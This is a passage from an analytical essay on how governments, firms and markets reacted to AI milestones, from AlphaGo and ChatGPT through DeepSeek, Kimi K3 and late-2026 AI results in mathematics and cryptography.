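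The two readings are closer than they appear, since Ding also calls Lee Sedol's defeat a turning point in how China saw AI. The largest rise in Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2016 came just after the match. In April, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission attended a workshop on what the match meant for military command. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) connects AlphaGo with the Chinese military's interest in "intelligentized" warfare. The workshop is the clearest Chinese response to AlphaGo because its title mentions the match, but it belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder.

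Kai-Fu Lee is also more reliable on investors and students than on the plan, though even there his chronology is imprecise. He presents the record venture funding of 2017, when Chinese companies received 48% of the world total for AI, as an answer to the government's call, but the government issued that call more than halfway through the year. According to Ding, Chinese investment in AI from 2014 to 2016 had already exceeded the total for all earlier years. Kai-Fu Lee ran a venture capital fund in Beijing, and a story of national awakening suited people raising money for AI as well as officials. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, finds that international capital and the Chinese state had come to describe AI in similar terms.

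On this evidence, Lee Sedol's defeat probably hastened a Chinese programme that senior engineers were already preparing, and may have made it more ambitious. Like the Senate clerk who recast an education bill as a defence measure after Sputnik, the engineers had a proposal under way when the match drew attention to AI, and they submitted it within two months.

### South Korea's trillion won

South Korea reacted much faster. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won on AI over five years, or $840 million according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Park said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it in good time how much AI mattered, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. She named the match as the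 reason for the programme, which is far more direct testimony than anything from China, but she had an obvious interest in tying the announcement to the week's biggest story.

South Korea's fund was modest for a response to a national shock. It came to about $170 million a year, while the United States had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Even if all the money was new, South Korea was promising to spend roughly as much per person as the United States already spent in an ordinary year.

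Some of the effort was probably being prepared before the match. The fund was to support a research centre that several private companies were setting up near Seoul, and two days is very little time to persuade competing companies to found one. The science ministry had also been promoting AI for years. In 2013 it announced that a computer would be the country's quiz champion in 2017. But the economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that investing in AI became "a popular government catchphrase" after the match, and that the government had paid it little attention before.

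In South Korea, too, specialists knew before the televised defeat that a machine could beat a Go professional. In February 2016, *AlphaGo의 인공지능* ("AlphaGo's Artificial Intelligence"; Kim, Ahn and Chu, 2016), a ministry-funded report, described the program's 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui. The president announced the fund only after AlphaGo had beaten a national hero on television. This favours the view that the shock prompted the fund, but the gap was only a few weeks, and officials may have been waiting for the result.

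The announcement did lead to further action. In August a government council chose AI as one of its national strategic projects and set aside 768 billion won, according to Lee Dong-uk of the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning. It is unclear how much of this overlapped with the trillion won that Park had promised. The companies' research institute opened in October and a long-term national plan followed in December, according to a timeline by SPRi, a Korean software policy institute. But Lee Dong-uk also describes fierce competition for the new money, in which some applicants presented existing projects as AI. In those cases, AlphaGo became a justification for work already under way.

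Evidence that the money closed the gap with other countries is harder to find. Analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* thought South Korean companies were far behind and would struggle to keep up with China and the United States. The government wrote another national strategy, *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019*, which contains a speech that still invoked Lee Sedol's defeat three and a half years after it happened.

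### Whether AlexNet lacked only drama

South Korea is stronger evidence that drama influences governments. The public defeat very probably determined when the president announced the fund, and may have determined its size. If a Korean champion had lost a televised photo-labelling contest in 2012, some government might have made a similar announcement.

AlphaGo had a different audience from AlexNet, and its task was also closer to a general's work than classifying images is, because it planned ahead against an opponent trying to defeat it. The military workshop of April 2016 shows that Chinese strategists saw the resemblance. Under the rule set out earlier, AlphaGo could raise V for an army as well as attract its attention.

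The AlphaGo match also came at a better time. Between 2012 and 2016, speech and image recognition became products, and Chinese companies were good at them. The SPRi timeline shows Japan starting an AI strategy council in April 2016, a month after the match, although no Japanese champion had lost. The United States, where few people had watched, formed its AI subcommittee in May. That governments acted within months of one another, even though the match drew very different audiences in their countries, suggests that four years of progress had also prepared them. AlphaGo could still have prompted all of these moves, since officials everywhere could read about it.

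In China, the match helped a group of engineers who had money for a study, access to the leadership and a programme to recommend. By Wu's account, they began discussing AI 2.0 only in July 2015, so an equally dramatic event in 2012 would have had much less to build on.

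## ChatGPT and DeepSeek: similar capability, different response

AlphaGo demonstrated a new ability in a public match, so it is hard to separate the effect of the spectacle from that of the result. Two later pairs of releases come closer to a natural experiment, because in each case the developer had made much of the capability public before rivals reacted. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 and its successors since 2020, but Google treated them as an emergency only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the low training cost of its V3 model in December 2024, but technology shares fell sharply only on 27 January 2025, a week after the company released its R1 model.

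### What was new about ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions. It trained both by nearly the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. People write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learns to imitate them.
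2. People rank several possible replies to the same message, and a second network learns to predict their rankings.
3. The model writes new replies, the second network scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The main change for ChatGPT was the use of dialogues as training examples. The underlying model, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022, so much of ChatGPT's ability was already months old at its release.

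The difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT was still noticeable. When OpenAI asked them about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example, and it admitted in the same post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

When ChatGPT launched, programmers could already use a similar model through OpenAI's API, but the closest equivalent, text-davinci-003, was also new, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. It was the first in its line to use full reinforcement learning from human feedback, while its predecessor had learned only from human demonstrations and highly rated samples. A rival watching the API in the summer of 2022 would therefore have seen a somewhat rougher model than the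 one that alarmed Google in December.

Several other things changed at the same time:

- **Price.** ChatGPT was free during its preview, while developers paid to use the API.
- **Interface.** Anyone could type a question on a web page and then ask a follow-up. The API was built for people who write software.
- **Behaviour.** ChatGPT could admit a mistake, question a false premise and turn down some harmful requests, which made it safer to offer to the public.
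- **Press framing.** Journalists soon presented ChatGPT as a possible replacement for Google's search engine. Few people had described GPT-3 that way.

*ChatGPT (Nov 2022)*, an anonymous reference page, repeats the common estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023. It attributes this rapid growth to the interface and free access, since it finds no new capability relative to text-davinci-003.

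### Google's emergency

By 22 December Google was treating ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to a *New York Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* cites a later Bloomberg report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had become personally involved in product development. Google's teams had a few months to add generative AI to every service with more than a billion users.

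Google can't have learned much from ChatGPT about what language models could do. Its own researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models. One of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, had found its unreleased chatbot LaMDA so convincing that he considered it sentient. DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, as ChatGPT was. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, noted that Sparrow could look things up on the internet, which ChatGPT could not do.

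Google did learn from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. Under the rule set out earlier, this raised V, because search revenue now seemed at risk, and lowered C, because a flawed product looked less likely to ruin a company's reputation. Pichai's later explanation fits this. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" in 2022 and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

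Pichai also said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" in any case. Google opened its first one, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT brought the launch forward only slightly. But he has a reason to play down OpenAI's influence, and the reorganisation that followed is harder to explain without it. In April 2023 Google announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, which Gwern had accused in 2020 of lacking conviction. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern writes that Pichai ordered the merger because of ChatGPT and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competing model, Gemini. Gwern also says this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single network that could play games, control robots and hold conversations. Gwern cites no internal documents, but dropping a promising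 line of research to catch up with a competitor fits the description of a crash programme.

Even so, Google took time to get results. It released the first Gemini model in December 2023, then had to apologise for the model's inaccurate images and text. Goldman dates the company's real recovery to Gemini 3, in November 2025.

The comparison between GPT-3 and ChatGPT works well for Google, which had the knowledge and the means to act before November 2022 but hurried only afterwards. But the comparison can't show whether Google hurried because its executives noticed ChatGPT or because its income was threatened, since ChatGPT's popularity caused both at the same time.

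### How states received ChatGPT

Chinese companies moved about as fast as Google. Baidu, which had bid for the AlexNet team in 2012, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023. One of the state's first visible responses was a set of draft rules for generative AI, which China's internet regulator published on 11 April. State-funded researchers took ChatGPT as a sign that they were behind, as Tang Jie's slides from that year show.

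There is little sign that Beijing launched a crash programme. Transformer points out that China's main blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop it. Investment was also much smaller in China than in the United States. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised around $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

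According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among officials in Washington after ChatGPT's release: that artificial general intelligence was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration concluded that it should slow China down by restricting its supply of chips. It had already begun to do this with the October 2022 controls, so ChatGPT gave officials a new reason to continue and tighten an existing policy.

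These responses are harder to interpret than Google's. Governments in 2020 had no unreleased chatbots of their own, and most officials had never used a language model. When they tried ChatGPT, they may have learned for the first time what such models could do, even though the information had been public for two years. The release may therefore have informed them as well as motivated them.

### DeepSeek's V3 and its $5.6 million

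DeepSeek released V3 at the end of December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the company said that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests. It also published an itemised training bill:

| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
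| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 processors, a version made for the Chinese market after the American export controls, and finished the main training in less than two months. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. Putting the active parameters into the formula used earlier for Chinese models gives

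6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about ten times GPT-3's training compute, at roughly the price that Gwern had estimated for GPT-3.

DeepSeek's cost figure was accurate for what it covered but easy to misread. The company assumed a rental price for the chips and stated that the total excluded earlier research and trial runs. If that earlier work cost as much relative to the final run as Cottier assumed for GPT-3, the whole project would have cost nearly $17 million. That is still cheap, and DeepSeek's figure was available to investors in December.

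### What R1 added

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 matched o1, OpenAI's model for problems that require long chains of reasoning. The company let anyone download R1, modify it and sell products based on it.

R1 was a technical advance as well as a publicity success. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the developers trained V3's base model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A simple program scored them, mainly on whether the final result was right, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The developers gave the model no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. During training, it began to write much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Its score on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians rose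 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

These figures are for R1-Zero, an experimental version whose output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers fixed this in R1 by adding examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

R1 was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, about 1/27 of the $60 OpenAI charged for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*.

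Because V3 and R1 were not equally capable, comparing the reactions to them shows little about whether people ignored R1's reasoning ability until it became famous. It shows more about how investors reacted to cheap training, since R1 was built on V3 and DeepSeek had already described the expensive part of the work in December.

DeepSeek had already put a preview of R1 on the web in November 2024, which helps narrow down the cause. *Reasoning Revealed*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that the model performed comparably to the preview of OpenAI's o1 on several tests and, unlike o1, showed its reasoning steps.

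| | R1 preview, November 2024 | V3, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model of similar ability | o1-preview | GPT-4o | o1 |
| Visible reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Free use on the web | 50 messages a day | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters open to download | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low training cost known | No | Yes | Yes, through V3 |

Neither of the first two releases caused a crash, so visible reasoning, free access and low cost were each insufficient alone. R1 was the first to combine all three. It also came from a Chinese company and was released in the week of a US presidential inauguration, whereas V3 had come out during the holidays.

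### The week between the release and the crash

The most informative comparison may be between the responses to the same model, R1, on 20 January and 27 January. DeepSeek published the paper, the parameters and the prices on the first day. American stock markets were closed that day for a public holiday, then traded for four days without a panic. On Monday 27 January, The Edge Singapore reported, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in value. The previous record for a one-day loss by a single company, also set by Nvidia, was about $279 billion.

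By then DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Investors worried that developers who could train good models so cheaply would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips, and NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* also mentions fears of greater competition. The model was the same as it had been seven days earlier, but more people were talking about it, which favours the view that a public shock was necessary.

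But people also spent that week testing R1. An investor who distrusted a little-known company's benchmark scores on 20 January could have seen many independent trials by the 27th, so some of the delay may have been the time it took to believe the result. The dollar loss is a poor measure of alarm, because Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion beforehand and even a small percentage fall would have been a large sum. The 17% drop is a better measure, and it was Nvidia's worst since March 2020.

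### What American leaders said and did

Politicians and executives reacted to R1 within days, and The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* collects their statements. President Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries". The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, used the same comparison. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was reportedly setting up "war rooms" to study R1, and Sam Altman promised better models from OpenAI.

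Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission on AI, revised his estimate that the United States was two to three years ahead of China and described DeepSeek's rise as a turning point. This was an informational effect on someone who followed the subject closely, though he learned how close the rival was, not what AI could do.

Many of the others drew the conclusion they already favoured, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. Schumer wanted Congress to invest in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for stricter controls on chip exports. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted to stop DeepSeek from exploiting American technology. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which he thought had held American companies back.

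The largest American moves of that month came too early to be responses to R1. Trump cancelled Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released the model. The next day, before markets had reacted, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The race with China was also already a familiar theme. Around the inauguration, Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts, had a full-page newspaper advertisement ready telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

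Six months later Trump declared at an event called "Winning the AI Race" that the United States would win it. His administration's plan from the same month called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more AI in government. R1 may have made it easier to win support for such a plan. But Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* traces the message about beating China largely to the industry, which had direct access to the White House through Sacks. He had held these views before R1. On the ladder of responses, those in the first weeks that can be clearly attributed to R1 are mostly notice by politicians and some extra effort by firms.

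### Whether the shock wears off

Markets barely reacted to DeepSeek's next major model, V4, unlike the last time. The company released a preview on 24 April 2026. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, described V4's prices as very low and noted its full support for Huawei chips. Weijin (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, writes that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% that day, taking the company's value above $5 trillion. On the next trading day, the South Korean and Taiwanese markets reached record highs.

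*DeepSeek's new AI model does not wow markets in fast-changing industry*, a Reuters report in Deccan Herald, gives analysts' reasons for the markets' muted response to DeepSeek's V4. In 2025 DeepSeek was almost unknown, and it did unexpectedly well when investors expected a few American firms to dominate. By 2026 investors expected new competitors to keep appearing. V4 also ranked among the leading models with downloadable parameters but didn't clearly beat the others, so DeepSeek no longer stood out even in China.

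A simple calculation shows how expectation alone can shrink a reaction. Suppose that a cheap rival model would reduce a chipmaker's value by a fraction L, and that investors think one will appear with probability p. The share price already includes part of the loss, so when the model does appear the price falls by

(1 − p) × L / (1 − p × L)

As a hypothetical example, if L is 20%, the shares fall by about 18% if investors had given the model a 10% chance, but by only about 2% if they had given it a 90% chance. The model matters just as much in both cases, so a small price move is weak evidence that investors consider a result unimportant.

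Investors may also have changed their minds about L. In January 2025 they feared that efficient training would reduce demand for chips, but fifteen months later Nvidia was worth far more than before the crash. Investors who had seen this had less reason to sell when V4 came out, whether or not they had expected its release.

If reactions simply faded with repetition, the next release should have caused even less of a stir. On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, unveiled Kimi K3. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reports that Moonshot claimed performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5, perhaps the strongest public model at the time, at $15 per million output tokens instead of $50. Many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model that good for another six months.

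The next day the chip manufacturer TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down only 1.2% in the early afternoon, a small fraction of its loss in 2025. The Nasdaq Composite index closed 1.4% lower, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A sell-off in chip shares had already begun, and The Next Web also blames the war in Iran and worries about interest rates, so Kimi K3's share of the fall is unknown. Still, how much a release surprised investors seems to explain their reaction better than how many releases came before it. V4 arrived roughly as investors expected and had little effect, while Kimi K3 came early and seems to have deepened the fall.

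By December 2025, strong new models from competitors were common, but a firm could still be as alarmed as ever when one threatened its own product. That month, three years after Google's emergency, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Gemini 3 was winning users. He delayed several projects, including advertising, so that more people could work on ChatGPT.

### Washington's reaction to later Chinese models

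The American government stayed interested in DeepSeek even as investors lost interest. Around the time of V4's release, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

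Kimi K3 drew a quicker and more specific response than R1 had:

- **17 July.** Sacks argued that the model showed the danger of regulating American companies. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his warning that "this is how you lose the AI race".
- **The following weekend.** Current and former advisers to Trump blamed American laboratories for falling behind. Sacks complained of "woke lobotomized models", according to Fortune (2026).
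- **22 July.** Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had built a platform to avoid detection, as reported in Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.
- **23 July.** The American and British governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation, which found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than other leading models at cyber tasks. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) adds that the administration had previously considered putting Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist.

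China's commerce ministry responded to the accusations and the threat of sanctions in a statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping had already told a conference in Shanghai that China would keep encouraging developers to release their models openly.

In January 2025, American leaders mostly made speeches. Eighteen months later, the government had a testing institute that could examine a new Chinese model within a week and a list of sanctions to consider. Based on research on focusing events, one would expect this after several similar shocks. A government that has organised to deal with a problem can also respond at a lower C the next time. The comparison is loose, though, because Kimi K3 was closer to the best American models than V4 was, and other events also affected relations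 between the two countries during those months.

### The House chairmen's report

Congress was the slowest to respond. Moolenaar warned about DeepSeek in January 2025, and that April his committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that accused Chinese models of censoring and manipulating information. On 29 April 2026, five days after V4's release, he and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened an investigation into American companies that build on Chinese models. The announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax.

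V4 is unlikely to have caused the investigation, despite the timing. In the letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) objected to the company's use of Qwen, an Alibaba model, in customer service. It quoted the chief executive's remark the previous October that Qwen was "fast and cheap". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had acknowledged in March that one of its products ran on an earlier Kimi model. The chairmen were reacting to American companies' adoption of Chinese models, which had grown over many months without a single dramatic release.

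In July they also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. They conceded in the letter that Chinese models can be competitive, cheaper and easier to customise, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) describes the talks with Airbnb and Anysphere up to then as productive.

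The chairmen published their findings on 20 November 2026, 22 months after R1. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they called the spread of Chinese models a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended banning them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

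Investors in January 2025 reacted to surprise, which passes within a day. The chairmen responded more slowly because they were reacting to dependence, which grows as more companies adopt a model. DeepSeek probably helped start the process, since Moolenaar's first report was about its models. But his committee exists to examine China, and it might have turned its attention to Airbnb and DoorDash even without R1.

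The response is also small so far. Two Republican chairmen wrote the report, which doesn't commit Congress or the administration to anything. Most of it is defensive, and only the proposal for American open models would have the United States compete for companies that now choose Chinese ones. To win over a customer like Airbnb, the American models would also have to be fast and cheap.

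## Whether governments respond to skill or to threat

The House chairmen were worried about American companies' dependence on Chinese models, and mediocre models would have worried them too if enough companies had adopted them. This suggests a test of the stakes view. If governments respond to threat rather than skill, they should stay calm about an impressive result that endangers nobody and react to a modest one that endangers them. Results of both kinds appeared within eight weeks in late 2026, in mathematics and in cryptography.

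### The theorems

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fell into 372 groups of results and included solutions to long-standing problems, according to Yang (2026) in *AI证明了黎曼猜想，丘成桐等数学家如何回应* ("AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis: how Shing-Tung Yau and other mathematicians responded"). Later that month OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

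A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain points, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved this with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

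The Riemann proof is a better test than GPT-3 was, because officials who did nothing could hardly have missed the result and had little reason to think it false. The news spread well beyond specialists through reports such as the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2022, told reporters within days that he was 98% or 99% sure the proof was right.

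The theorem gave governments nothing to use or fear. Mathematicians had long worked on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and Maynard said he believed it as much the day before the proof as the day after. Knowing it is true does not help anyone decrypt a secret message. The method was potentially more important than the theorem, since a model that can prove it may be able to do other things, but officials had to infer that themselves.

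### Who reacted to them

As of 5 December, no government appears to have announced a programme, a budget or an inquiry because of these results. Much of the alarm came from the industry. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley leaders warned about losing human control and called for limits on AI.

China is the most interesting case, because it is a rival state with strong mathematicians and a conference for Riemann's 200th birthday opened in Shenzhen on the day of the announcement. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who heads a college at Tsinghua University, gave interviews there. He complained that a few American companies control the most powerful AI computing for research and restrict Chinese scholars' access to some of it, and said that correcting this would take action at the national level. The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published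 the complaint in *数学进入了一个新纪元* ("Mathematics has entered a new era") (Long, 2026). Yau also said that Chinese mathematics had a window in which to catch up, and Yang quotes him as saying that it will pass in an instant.

Chinese researchers had made much the same complaint about GPT-3. Yau fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur because he has found a good moment to ask for more money for basic science, though so far he has only asked. *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”不必慌* (2026), a calmer commentary in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, told readers not to panic. *有人欢呼历史性成就，有人担忧数学将终结* ("Some cheer a historic achievement, others fear the end of mathematics"), a *Global Times* report by Yu and Zhen (2026), quoted analysts who wanted humans to keep control of AI.

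American officials did eventually mention AI's success in mathematics, but they did so in a warning about encryption.

### An attack that nobody can run

The encryption that protects most internet traffic relies on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a big enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but standards bodies have chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Several of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. To break them, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in the hundreds these systems use. "Structured" lattices follow a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes the system faster but may help an attacker.

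On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, found by an internal Claude model. It had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, for a lattice with a fixed number of blocks of size n, as

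n^O(log n)

This is "quasi-polynomial", which means it grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. If the hidden constants were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2^64 to 2^81 steps. An attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

The hidden constants are enormous, however. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already far out of reach. The two standards also gain strength by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so the improvement does not apply to them directly.

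The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest security level each use allows, and standardising alternatives based on other kinds of mathematics. Anthropic's other findings were reassuring because they strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

Officials responded calmly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said Anthropic's research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026). In a statement on 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets American civilian standards, said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). But it told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, citing rapid advances in quantum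 computing and in "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

### The discoveries that remain secret

Separate findings explain some of this urgency. On 2 December the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The three agencies judged that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". They introduced the subject by noting that the latest models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, an ability with "real implications" for cryptography.

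Officials have not identified the affected systems. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that Britain had learned of the discovery through classified channels, that it was new and valid, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi 2026) cites press reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had made unpublished findings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collects outsiders' guesses, several of which suggest a widely used method based on elliptic curves, but no agency has confirmed them.

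The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades and to find and remove several encryption methods it does not approve for those networks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, note that the NSA's guidance does not describe any of the methods as broken and leaves the lattice standards unchanged.

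A government can have good reason to hurry even if no attack is imminent, because adversaries can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is to add the years an upgrade will take to the years the data must stay secret. If the upgrade takes 9 years and the secrets must last 15, an attack that arrives within the next 24 years will expose some of them.

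| Results | What outsiders could examine | Danger, according to officials or experts | Official response by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, October and November | Manuscripts and machine-checked proofs | None directly | No known programme |
| Lattice attack, 30 November | Papers and proofs | No practical threat at present | Reassurance |
| Undisclosed discoveries, 2 December | Nothing | Real, but not immediate | Orders and advice to upgrade faster |

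Officials responded most strongly to results that no member of the public had seen, and most weakly to the most admired ones. This fits the stakes view well and the shock view badly, since most of the public alarm about current encryption came after the agencies' warning. Publicity did matter to the reassurance, though, because NIST would have had little reason to declare its confidence in the standards if Anthropic's announcement had not made people doubt them.

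Skill and threat are also harder to separate than the table suggests. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's, that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was a basic assumption in theoretical computer science about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. An official who dismissed the refutation as pure theory would have missed its use in attacking cryptography.

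### Defence without pursuit

The official responses in cryptography were reassurance, advice and faster upgrades, not attempts to build a model that could make such discoveries. The companies also responded defensively. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which compete fiercely in AI, joined five other firms in a statement supporting the faster transition.

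Under the rule set out earlier, defence has a high s and a manageable C. The replacement standards already exist, so an upgrade protects most of what is at stake, and it works against both foreign states and criminals. Building a better codebreaking model would not protect American messages. The United States also had less to gain from a programme to match the discoveries, because American companies had made them.

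In a state without such companies, intelligence agencies would not need to wait for what Horowitz calls a demonstration point, since they already know the value of reading a rival's messages. China or Russia may therefore have started work on AI codebreaking in the past few weeks, or long before. Such a project would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, so the lack of news about one is very weak evidence that none exists.

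Rivalry is easier to see between firms than between governments. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Williams thinks this would have been huge news on any other day. Anthropic appears to have outdone OpenAI, but the better result alone does not show that Anthropic changed its plans in response. The two mathematicians may have been working on the problem before OpenAI published.

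### Japan's Fifth Generation as the mirror case

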